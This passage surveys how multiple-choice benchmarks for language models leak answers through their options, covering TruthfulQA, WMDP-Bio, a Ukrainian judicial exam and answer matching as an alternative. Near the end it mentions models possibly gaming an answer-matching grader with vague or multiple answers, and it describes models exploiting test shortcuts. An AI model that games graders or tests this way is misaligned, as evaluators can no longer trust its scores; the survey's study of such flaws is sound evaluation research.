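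A revised version of the test reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a system given only the endings scored 80.6% on the original test and 69.1% on the revised one. Given the whole story, it scored 90.1% and 82.0%, so most of its advantage over guessing still came from the endings.

### TruthfulQA and its two-option version

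*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer with a common misconception. The benchmark was intended mainly for free answers, and each question came with several right and wrong reference answers to help with grading, many of them paraphrases of one another. A multiple-choice version reused these, with one right answer and four or five wrong ones per question. It originally used cloze scoring, but other testers later began to show models the whole list of options, which made the paraphrases a clue to the right answer.

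The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, described a simple procedure that could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. It combines two rules:

- Eliminate any option that implies another one, because both would then be right and the item has only one key. "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so it cannot be the key.
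- Pick the odd one out, such as the only option according to which nothing will happen.

When the language model Gemini applied the rules to 256 questions, it chose the correct answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each right answer with one wrong answer that expresses the misconception, in a similar length and format where possible. They argue that earlier results are probably still valid. If models had been using the extra options as clues, capable models should have done worse without them, but nearly all did better. This is weak evidence, because having only two options raises chance accuracy from about 20% to 50%. A model with 60% on five options would need 75% on two to keep the same chance-corrected score. The close correlation between models' scores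 on the two versions is more persuasive, though it would also appear if all models had gained about equally from the clues.

The new pairs still differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reduced each of the 1,580 answers to six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length and how varied its words are. A simple classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Without the count of negations, it scored 62.5%. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This pattern is hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions, where the natural answer is often "No".

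Namjoo and colleagues also applied the six features to 13 other benchmarks. They compared the results by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier rates a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. TruthfulQA's AUC was 0.715. HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, had an AUC of 0.973 because its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. PIQA's AUC was 0.509, barely above guessing.

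To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the overall pattern and refitted the classifier, until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. They then restored any pair that did not raise the AUC above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which 14 models ranked much as they did on the full set (a correlation of 0.915). The procedure guards only against clues that the six features capture, and a more powerful classifier can find others.

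### A classifier that sees only the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained on a benchmark's own training items if it had any, and otherwise on half of the test items, testing on the other half. The last column below is corrected for chance in the usual way.

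| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the stem | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag intended to avoid the full set's faults. When given only the endings, models without special training score lower on it than on HellaSwag. The trained classifier scored higher, so the selection had made the clues harder to use without special training but had not removed them.

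Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro, whose extra distractors came from GPT-4 Turbo, has a corrected score of 34%, compared with 19% for MMLU, which is consistent with their suspicion. But the two benchmarks also contain different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distractors.

These results show that right and wrong options are *separable*, meaning that a program can learn from labelled examples to tell them apart. A model that takes the test normally has not had this training. When shown only the options on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B picked the right one 23% of the time without the training and 41% after it. Even the untrained model might not use the clues when it can also read the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. A high classifier score is a reason to distrust a benchmark, but it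 cannot show how much of another model's score came from clues.

### Cheating or inferring the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models choices-only versions of ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, with solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. It is tempting to conclude that such models cheat on the full test too. Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for the scores:

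- **Memorised answers.** They showed the question with four identical options, four blank ones or none, and asked for the letter of the key. Only a model that had memorised the item could know it. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and barely.
- **Clues in single options.** They showed each option alone and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted the key and one distractor, it earned half a mark. On ARC and MMLU, scores were lower than when the model saw all four options, which suggests that it also used the relations between them.
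- **Guessing the question.** They had the model write a question to fit the options and then answer its own question. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as the ordinary choices-only test. They examined 43 ARC items on which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and then picked the key. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the hidden one.

For the item with the options coal, oil, natural gas and solar, a model might guess that the question is about renewable energy. It would then need to know which of the four is renewable, which is what the item tests.

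Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models owe their high ranks to clues in the options when the question is visible. They collected 820 questions in pairs from six commonsense datasets. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A model that ignores the question can therefore score no better than 50%, whatever clues the options contain. Models that owed their high ranks to clues should have dropped on the paired set, but the order of 12 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples.

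The unchanged ranking is good evidence that no model relied on clues far more than the rest. It is weaker evidence about whether clues raised the scores, because they could have helped every model by a similar amount without changing the ranking.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the choices-only test with 12 newer models on three benchmarks, with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the choices. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the model saw the question, but in only 15 when it did not.

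The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning. Some were shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, identified what the options had in common or guessed what the question was. On ARC, these guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when the model chose the correct answer and 9% when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

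The difference between 83% and 9% does not prove that guessing the question caused the success. A model could choose an option from a shallow clue and then make up a question to fit it, and a question made to fit the correct option is more likely to resemble the original. Balepur and colleagues found some support for trusting the models' written reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned clues that the researchers had planted. They treat the reasoning as soft evidence of how the models chose.

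The disagreement depends on what would happen if the clue were removed. The clue inflates a model's score only if the model would then get the item wrong. A model that knows the answer would still get it right, even if it can also choose correctly without seeing the question. A choices-only score does not distinguish these cases. If a model scores 80% with the questions and 40% without them, clues may account for anything from none to half of its correct answers, so subtracting one score from the other would be a mistake. Paired questions are a better check because the clue cannot help with both.

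### A judicial exam filtered against one model

A common remedy is to delete the items that a model can answer without the stem. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine had published for testing appeal court candidates. Obvious clues were weak, since always choosing A scored 28.9% and choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1%. A search for the options' wording in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws found the correct option in only 12.8% of items, so the correct options were not simply the ones that quote a statute.

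The remaining clue was plausibility. One item asks what children under 14 may do on their own. The correct option includes "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows that the legal phrase uses "minor" can reject that option without seeing the question.

Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of every item in eight random orders. Haiku chose the correct answer in 38.3% of attempts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It was correct all eight times on 1,419 items, while guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly five or more times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, slightly below chance.

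Other models still found the key. Ovcharov scored 18 of them on the remaining items and compared each result with what the model's preference for certain letters would have earned by itself:

habit score = sum over A to D of (share of the model's answers on that letter × share of keys on that letter)

| Model | Accuracy without the stem | Habit score | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
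| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows why the correction matters. It answered A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29% of them, so it appeared to recognise correct answers when it was only repeating a letter. No model left out of the table had an excess above 3.1 points.

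The items that the filter rejected did have a real weakness, since 11 of the 12 other models that Ovcharov tested scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on a sample of them without the stem. But the filter removed only the items that Haiku could solve this way, and stronger models could solve many more.

Ovcharov also separated letter preferences from content by a more direct method, the *forced-slot estimator*, on 400 of the kept items. It puts the key in each of the four places in turn and measures accuracy each time. If a model ignores the content and picks A, B, C and D at fixed rates, its accuracy with the key at A is simply its rate of picking A, and so on for the other letters. Those rates add up to 1, so

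accuracy(key at A) + accuracy(key at B) + accuracy(key at C) + accuracy(key at D) = 1

and the average is 25%, however strong the preference. Any excess must come from the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the key at A and 65.0% with it at D, but its four accuracies added up to 1.43, an average of 35.7%. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for a place and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

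Rewording the prompt and relabelling the options made little difference. Asking Sonnet to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when it saw the question. Without the question, its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The exam had been public since July 2024, so models might also have memorised it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor in each item of a sample and asked models to reproduce it, because an examiner's invented wording cannot be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But neither model was more likely to find the key without the stem on those items. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the exam was published, had an excess of only 1.2 points, but it is also a weaker model, so lack of exposure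 may not be the reason.

Replacing the distractors worked no better than filtering. Ovcharov exchanged them for right answers to other questions, so that every option was a true statement of law. On 197 items, Sonnet's accuracy without the stem dropped from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below the 25% expected by chance means that the options still carry information. The borrowed answers resembled one another, which made the correct answer the odd one out. A test-taker could reverse the clue, but one who chose at random among the three options that Sonnet did not pick would be right only 27.7% of the time, so Ovcharov overstates the problem in calling the new set just as exploitable. Someone who noticed the odd one out could do better.

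Distractors that Sonnet wrote itself may have made the problem worse. Sonnet found the key in 38.1% of 113 items with these distractors, compared with 27.4% for the originals, though the difference could be due to chance.

LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss university law exams, had no such leak. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option items without the questions, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% with them. Every LEXam option refers to numbered statements in the stem, as in "i and iii", so the options mean little when the stem is hidden. Ovcharov concludes that the form of the options determines whether they can leak the answer. This explanation is convincing, but the two exams also differ in country, language and level. Rewriting the same questions in both forms would test it better.

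Ovcharov did not give the choices-only test to lawyers. They might also recognise many of the correct answers without seeing the questions, in which case GPT-5.6's score of 51.5% would largely reflect knowledge of Ukrainian law. An exam for judges is partly meant to test that knowledge, but it should also test whether candidates can tell which rule answers the question.

### Shortcuts in a safety test

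Clues in the options can raise a model's score. On most benchmarks this makes the model look better than it is, but on a test of dangerous knowledge it can make a successful safety measure look like a failure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and checked the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions used as a proxy for such knowledge. If the wording of the options reveals the correct answers, a model that never learned the material can still score well above chance.

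Choosing the longest option scored 46%. Three other language models scored between 50.1% and 54.7% without seeing the questions, and all three chose the correct option on the same 405 items. O'Brien and colleagues removed these items to make a *robust* subset of 868. Those figures imply that the three models would score between 27% and 34% on the subset without the questions, so its options give them far fewer usable clues. The judicial exam suggests that a stronger model may find more.

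The table compares a model trained on unfiltered data with two trained on filtered data. All of them saw the questions.

| Training data | All items | The 405 shortcut items | Robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered models scored about 15 points above chance on the full benchmark and about 9 points above chance on the robust subset. Part of what looked like remaining knowledge on the full benchmark therefore probably came from using clues in the wording of the options.

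Many of the shortcut items evidently do test knowledge. Strong filtering of biology from the training data lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust subset. It should have made little difference if models answered these items by length and style alone. The three models used to identify the items had also learned biology, and could have recognised some correct answers because they were plausible. Removing the items therefore discards some valid evidence along with the clues.

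O'Brien and colleagues also made a cloze subset of 1,076 items, which leaves out questions that make sense only when the options are shown. The filtered models scored at about chance on this subset under length-corrected cloze scoring. Further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised the filtered models' accuracy on the robust subset by only about two points, so unfamiliarity with multiple choice does not explain their low scores there.

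O'Brien and colleagues tried to recover the dangerous knowledge missing from the filtered models by manipulating the models' internal activity. This raised the models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the manipulation brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A tester who saw only the multiple-choice scores might have concluded that the models still had the dangerous knowledge.

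### Rules for writing options

Many clues can be avoided when the item is written. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, had language models draft questions about Kiswahili and English for early reading lessons, then check the drafts against a list of rules:

- The stem must not reveal the answer.
- The options must be similar in length.
- Every distractor must be plausible.
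- General reasoning alone must not be enough to find the key.

They also checked that the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The first human reviewer still dropped 12 of 150 Kiswahili candidate questions, some of which were short-answer. Most of the 12 duplicated other questions, but in some the stem gave the answer away. A choices-only test would have missed the questions with giveaway stems, since it leaves out the stem.

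To show why distractors should belong to the same category as the key, Balepur and colleagues use an item about exothermic reactions, which give off heat. The key was a car engine, and the distractors were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead.

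In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues recommend producing right and wrong options in the same way. HellaSwag, where only the wrong options came from a language model, had the highest accuracy of their three benchmarks when models saw only the options. The Story Cloze Test shows that using the same writer for both is not enough, because a writer's style changes when the task is to write something wrong.

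Such rules can remove differences in length, hedging, grammar and category, but not in plausibility, as long as the options are full statements and only the key is true. Paired questions can remove that clue too, because each option is the key to one question and a distractor for the other. A model that picks "the sun" both times because it is attractive in itself gets one question right and the other wrong. It is hard to find two good questions for the same options. Balepur and Rudinger started with 7,611 questions and could pair only 820.

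## Recognising an answer and producing one

Paired questions stop a model from scoring well on the options alone, but it still has to pick from a short list. Critics argue that picking is the wrong task for most purposes, however well the test writers choose the options. Their argument has three premises:

1. People mostly use language models to produce answers.
2. To choose correctly, a model only has to separate the key from the distractors on the list.
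3. Separating them is often easier than producing the key.

If all three are true, a multiple-choice score can be higher than the ability that users care about.

### What people use models for

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) compare the tasks used to test language models with the requests people make of them. Multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM (a broad test suite), 71% in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They estimate that at most 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare things.

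The mismatch matters less if a test is only meant to measure an underlying ability. A written driving test doesn't resemble driving, but it can still show whether someone knows the rules. Some systems also use a model to choose between answers, for instance to rank search results or grade another model. A free-answer exam would not resemble ordinary use much more closely. In a second collection of conversations, only 6.3% of requests were factual questions, while most people wanted code, longer texts or explanations.

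### Choosing and producing as tasks

Chandak and colleagues state the second premise formally. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. A free answer is right if it belongs to A, which may have many members. In a multiple-choice item, the model receives one member of A along with a few texts outside A, and has to pick out the member of A.

The options can let a model answer by a different method. Suppose an item asks which number solves x³ + x = 30 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that cannot solve the equation can try each number until it finds that 27 + 3 = 30. The item is worded properly, and checking a solution is a real skill, but a different one from solving equations.

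The third premise has exceptions. Naming a prime number above 100, such as 101, takes far less calculation than picking the only prime from four ten-digit numbers. Producing an answer tends to get easier as the number of correct answers grows, and choosing one gets harder as the distractors get closer to the key. Researchers therefore need to measure, for each test, whether a multiple-choice score overstates the ability to produce answers.

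### Options before the reasoning, after it or not at all

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared how well models recognise and produce answers on 15 benchmarks. Ten were originally multiple choice, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The other five, on mathematics, programming and economics, originally had free answers. Most of the wrong options added to these came from incorrect answers that other models had given. The first version covered 25 models, and the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 27.

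The models wrote out their reasoning in three main conditions:

| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| No options | Reasons and gives a free answer |
| Options first | Sees the options, reasons and picks one |
| Options last | Reasons and gives a free answer, then sees the options and picks one |

Every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher with the options first than with no options, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Small models tended to do better without options because difficult distractors misled them. Multiple-choice scores can therefore understate what small models can do and overstate what large models can do.

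Some of the advantage is luck, since a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess. Raman and colleagues estimated this part using the simple assumptions behind the correction for chance. On four-option items, a model that gets 60% when it answers freely should get 0.60 + 0.40/4, or 70%, if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it gets 90% when shown the options first, guessing explains 10 of the 30 extra points and leaves a gap of 20. Reasoning models generally still had a positive gap after this adjustment, and most of the leading open ones had a larger gap than any other model.

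Another possible explanation is that models work out a slightly wrong answer and pick the option closest to it. Raman and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got right when given the options first but wrong without them. Picking the closest option accounted for about 23% of these successes for reasoning models. The share was higher for some other models, at 59% for Gemma 3 27B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

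The options can also help in a fairer way, by showing what kind of answer the question requires. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a strict program that rounds the correct value to as many decimals as the model gives. If the correct value is 2.884, the program accepts 2.9 but rejects 2.89. A person might accept both, so some of the gap could come from such near misses.

The condition with the options last helps to rule this out, because a model whose free answer was right but in the wrong form could still pick the right letter. For models without built-in reasoning, Raman and colleagues gave credit if either the free answer or the later choice was correct, and allowed no further reasoning between the two. The three largest of these models still scored lower than they did with the options first. The gap was wider for the Qwen3 reasoning models, which can switch their reasoning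 off for the second step. Seeing the options before reasoning evidently helped in a way that guessing, strict grading and trouble with letters do not explain, though it could have helped by clarifying an ambiguous question.

The researchers call the remaining advantage exploitation, a term that covers strategies from spotting an oddly worded option to substituting numbers into an equation. Balepur and colleagues point out that some of these strategies require knowledge of the subject. That makes little difference to someone who wants to know how well a model answers without options, because none of the strategies will be available.

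Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free answers if the model reasons only before it sees the options. Grading stays easy because a program can still check the letters. But a model may fail to match its own answer to the options. By their count, Qwen2.5-72B gave a correct free answer and then chose a wrong letter 40% of the time, compared with 9% for Llama 3 70B. Models whose reasoning cannot be turned off can also start reasoning again once the options appear.

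Making the wrong options harder is a less dependable remedy. According to the lay summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, it does not reliably remove the advantage. The choices-only results for MMLU-Pro suggest the same.

The same summary reports that the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. For example, an MMLU-Pro question that Chandak and colleagues print asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.88 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the correct answer is 0. Gemma 3 27B correctly calculated 2.88 for the gas but left out the surroundings. None of the ten options was 2.88, so it picked the closest, 3.2. A tester who saw only that choice might suspect an arithmetic error, but the mistake was about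 what "total" includes.

### "None of the above"

A tester can keep the multiple-choice format and still make elimination risky by sometimes leaving out the correct answer. In a quarter of four-option questions, Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "No other option is correct", and in the rest they replaced a random wrong one with it. They used this wording instead of "none of the above" because they shuffled the options. A model that always picks this option is right a quarter of the time, which is chance accuracy.

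Even when reasoning models had first answered freely, most of them scored 10 to 20 points lower with this option in the list than they did on ordinary multiple choice. The table shows how often four models chose it, depending on whether the key was missing:

| Model | Chose it when the key was missing | Chose it when the key was listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 10% |
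| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 23% |

DeepSeek-R1 seldom chose "none of the above" when the correct answer was listed, but it chose a distractor in 42% of the questions without a correct answer. We would expect this from a model that eliminates the worst options and keeps what is left. Qwen2.5 and Gemma, however, chose "none of the above" about as often whether or not the correct answer was listed, so their lower scores may reflect trouble with the format as much as elimination.

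In the earlier test by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did here when the key was missing. They used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so it is unlikely to have failed because it didn't know the subject. But they replaced the key in every item, so a model that always chose "None of the above" would have scored 100%. The mixed design avoids this weakness.

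Neither design measures the ability to produce an answer. If the right answer is 12 but is missing from the options, a model that calculates 17 will find no match, choose "none of the above" and earn full marks. "None of the above" also fits badly with questions that ask for the *best* answer, because once the right answer is removed, the best remaining option may still be reasonable.

### Answer matching

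The direct alternative is to remove the options and grade what the model writes. In answer matching, the grading model is also given the reference answer, so it only has to compare the two, not solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues told the matcher to accept an answer only if it contained at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog" but not the reverse. A number had to be within 1% of the reference.

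They first tried the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based program can grade these answers almost perfectly, so they used its marks as the standard for judging other methods. They also had a multiple-choice version of the same problems. For each problem, they compared Qwen2.5-7B's mark under each method with its mark from the program.

A plain percentage of agreement would be misleading here. If a model is right on 70% of questions, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with the true marks 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used *Scott's π*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

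π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of questions on which the two methods' marks agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the two methods mark shares p and q of the answers as correct, and m is the average of p and q, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². The agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

In an invented example with 100 problems, a model answers 50 correctly without options and 74 with them:

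| | Right by choice | Wrong by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right as a free answer | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong as a free answer | 29 | 21 |

The marks agree on 45 + 21 = 66 problems, so Pₒ is 0.66. The average of 0.50 and 0.74 is 0.62, so Pₑ is 0.62² + 0.38², or 0.53. Scott's π is (0.66 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.28. Most of the agreement would be expected from unrelated marks with the same averages.

The measured values on MATH were:

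| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Grading by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 had to judge answers on its own, and it did worse than a model with less than 1% of its parameters that only had to compare answers with the reference. Under ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors came from giving the model credit for problems it had failed to solve when it had to produce its own answer. Cloze scores were almost unrelated to the true marks. Cloze scoring leaves no room for working, so it is poorly suited to competition mathematics.

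Two test formats can give similar average scores but agree poorly on which problems a model solves. When the model judged each option separately, it had to accept the key and reject every distractor to get the mark, a task that Chandak and colleagues consider equivalent to handling "none of the above". It scored about 50%, almost the same as the 52% from answer matching, but often succeeded on different problems.

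The comparison favours answer matching because the matcher and the rule-based program graded the same free answer, whereas the multiple-choice mark came from a separate attempt at the problem. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so even two free attempts would not agree perfectly. A second free attempt would have shown how much of the drop from 0.97 to 0.26 comes from this variation. Random variation is very unlikely to explain the whole drop, because it would produce errors in both directions, and most of the errors were in the model's favour.

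### Human grading, rankings and cost

Mathematics already has rule-based graders, so answer matching is most useful for answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, using free-form answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers for each benchmark by comparing them with the reference, using web searches and calculators when needed. They also marked whether each question made sense without options and had only one correct answer, and the analysis included only the questions that met both conditions.

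The better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and grading without a reference answer both did much worse. When strong models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

On the GPQA Diamond questions that passed the checks, models were more than 20 points less accurate when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from options. The best model scored 60% without options. Blind guessing on the questions it missed would have raised that to 70%, so guessing explains at most about half of the drop.

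The order of the models changed too. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they answered freely. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA ranking rests on only 126 questions, where a score of 60% has a standard error of about four points, so small changes in rank mean little, but some of the changes were statistically significant. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that moved up did so because they were developed for chat, which is plausible but untested.

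Evaluating 17 models on both benchmarks cost no more with answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 than with multiple choice, and matching with Llama 4 Scout could cost less. Models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, got a result that was not among the options, and then tried again or went through the options one by one. Running the matcher added little to the total cost.

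### Rejecting one's own answers

The Chronologic benchmark compares recognising and producing more directly. Underwood and colleagues tested whether multiple choice could stand in for writing a historically plausible answer. They took free answers that had scored below 0.5 on the benchmark's scale and asked the model that had written each one to choose between it and the right answer from a historical text.

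Every reasoning model rejected its own weak answers more often than chance, with accuracies from 71% to 84% (42% to 68% after correction for chance). Even when these models had failed to produce a good answer, they could usually recognise one. A multiple-choice version of the benchmark would therefore have overstated how well they write, and Underwood and colleagues decided against it.

They contrast this with a 2024 claim by West and colleagues that language models acquire the ability to generate more effectively than the ability to understand. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise and hard to do, or because reasoning models have shifted the balance between the two abilities.

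The rejected answers were a model's imitations of historical writing, so the model could often pick the authentic text by its style, without judging whether the content suited the period and the writer. Pairing each weak answer with a better one by the same model would remove most of this clue. Still, recognising authentic style is part of the task, and the models that recognised it had not produced it themselves.

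Some models on Chronologic also changed order when they had to write their own answers. On the questions with gaps to fill, an instruction-tuned version of Talkie 1930, the model trained on old texts, scored 37.4% under cloze scoring, against 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. With written answers, Talkie scored 6.3% and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen scored 19.1%. Underwood and colleagues treat cloze scoring as a measure of how closely a model's probabilities follow the writing of a period, which matters to a historian studying that writing. They use written answers to measure whether the model can produce one suitable answer, which matters more to a student using a chatbot.

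### Questions that answer matching cannot grade

Removing the options makes many questions unusable. Raman and colleagues kept 7,130 of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions after removing those with phrases such as "which of the following" or with unfinished stems. Chandak and colleagues filtered more strictly, first using a language model to cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500. Human graders then kept 493 of a sample of 800. This implies that fewer than a third of the original questions are suitable, although the estimate is rough because the sample was balanced by subject. GPQA Diamond lost a smaller share, with 126 of 198 questions remaining.

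Removing questions that are unsuitable for use without answer options changes a benchmark's mix of subjects. Questions in law, psychology and history often depend on their options or have several defensible answers, while questions in science and engineering more often have a single numerical answer. Test writers can keep more questions by rewording them or listing several reference answers, but this takes work.

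Having one reference answer causes trouble in both formats. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, Ash passes a test on the second attempt, and the question is how Ash will feel. The key is "accomplished", but people rated "proud" as more plausible. A multiple-choice test marks "proud" wrong, and so would a strict matcher with "accomplished" as its only reference. Translations, summaries and computer programs have too many good answers to list. Chandak and colleagues recommend other methods for these tasks, such as running a program to see whether it works.

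A model might also learn to satisfy the matcher without giving a proper answer, by writing something vague or naming several possible answers so that one might match. The matcher's instructions allow an answer to contain more than the reference, which may leave room for this. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings hardly depended on which of three matchers they used, and saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers. But none of the tested models gave answers designed to deceive the matcher, and developers who optimise for a score may produce models that do. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

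### Repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice is worth keeping for some purposes if test writers borrow methods from education. Besides scoring rules that discourage guessing and paired questions that expose clues, they recommend three changes:

- Writers should check every item against a published list of rules, as exam boards do, and release the completed checklist with the benchmark.
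- They should keep adding new questions, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training.
- They should use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together.

Land and Bikel used the last of these to search for wrong answer keys. It can separate questions with the same success rate. If only one model in ten gets a question right, the question is probably just hard when that model is the strongest, but the key may well be wrong when that model is the weakest.

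These repairs improve the items but do not change the task. Balepur and colleagues would restrict multiple choice to reading comprehension and to checking objective facts, and they propose two formats for other abilities. One is the free short answer, which educators call *constructed response*. In the other, a model chooses an option and explains the choice. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" but then writes that all three are forms of energy. The explanation gives the correct answer, while an ordinary score would record only the error. However, graders need a reliable way to assess explanations, and a model's explanation does not always reflect how it made the choice.

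Balepur and colleagues disagree with Chandak and colleagues less than it first appears, since both groups want more free answers. Balepur and colleagues oppose abandoning multiple choice because they doubt that the main alternative, having people or models judge replies to typical requests, can cover every subject or give reproducible scores. They also note that such judgments are easy to game. Answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues tested later the same year, meets part of this objection because comparing an answer with a reference depends less on opinion. The objection still applies to questions without a single short answer.

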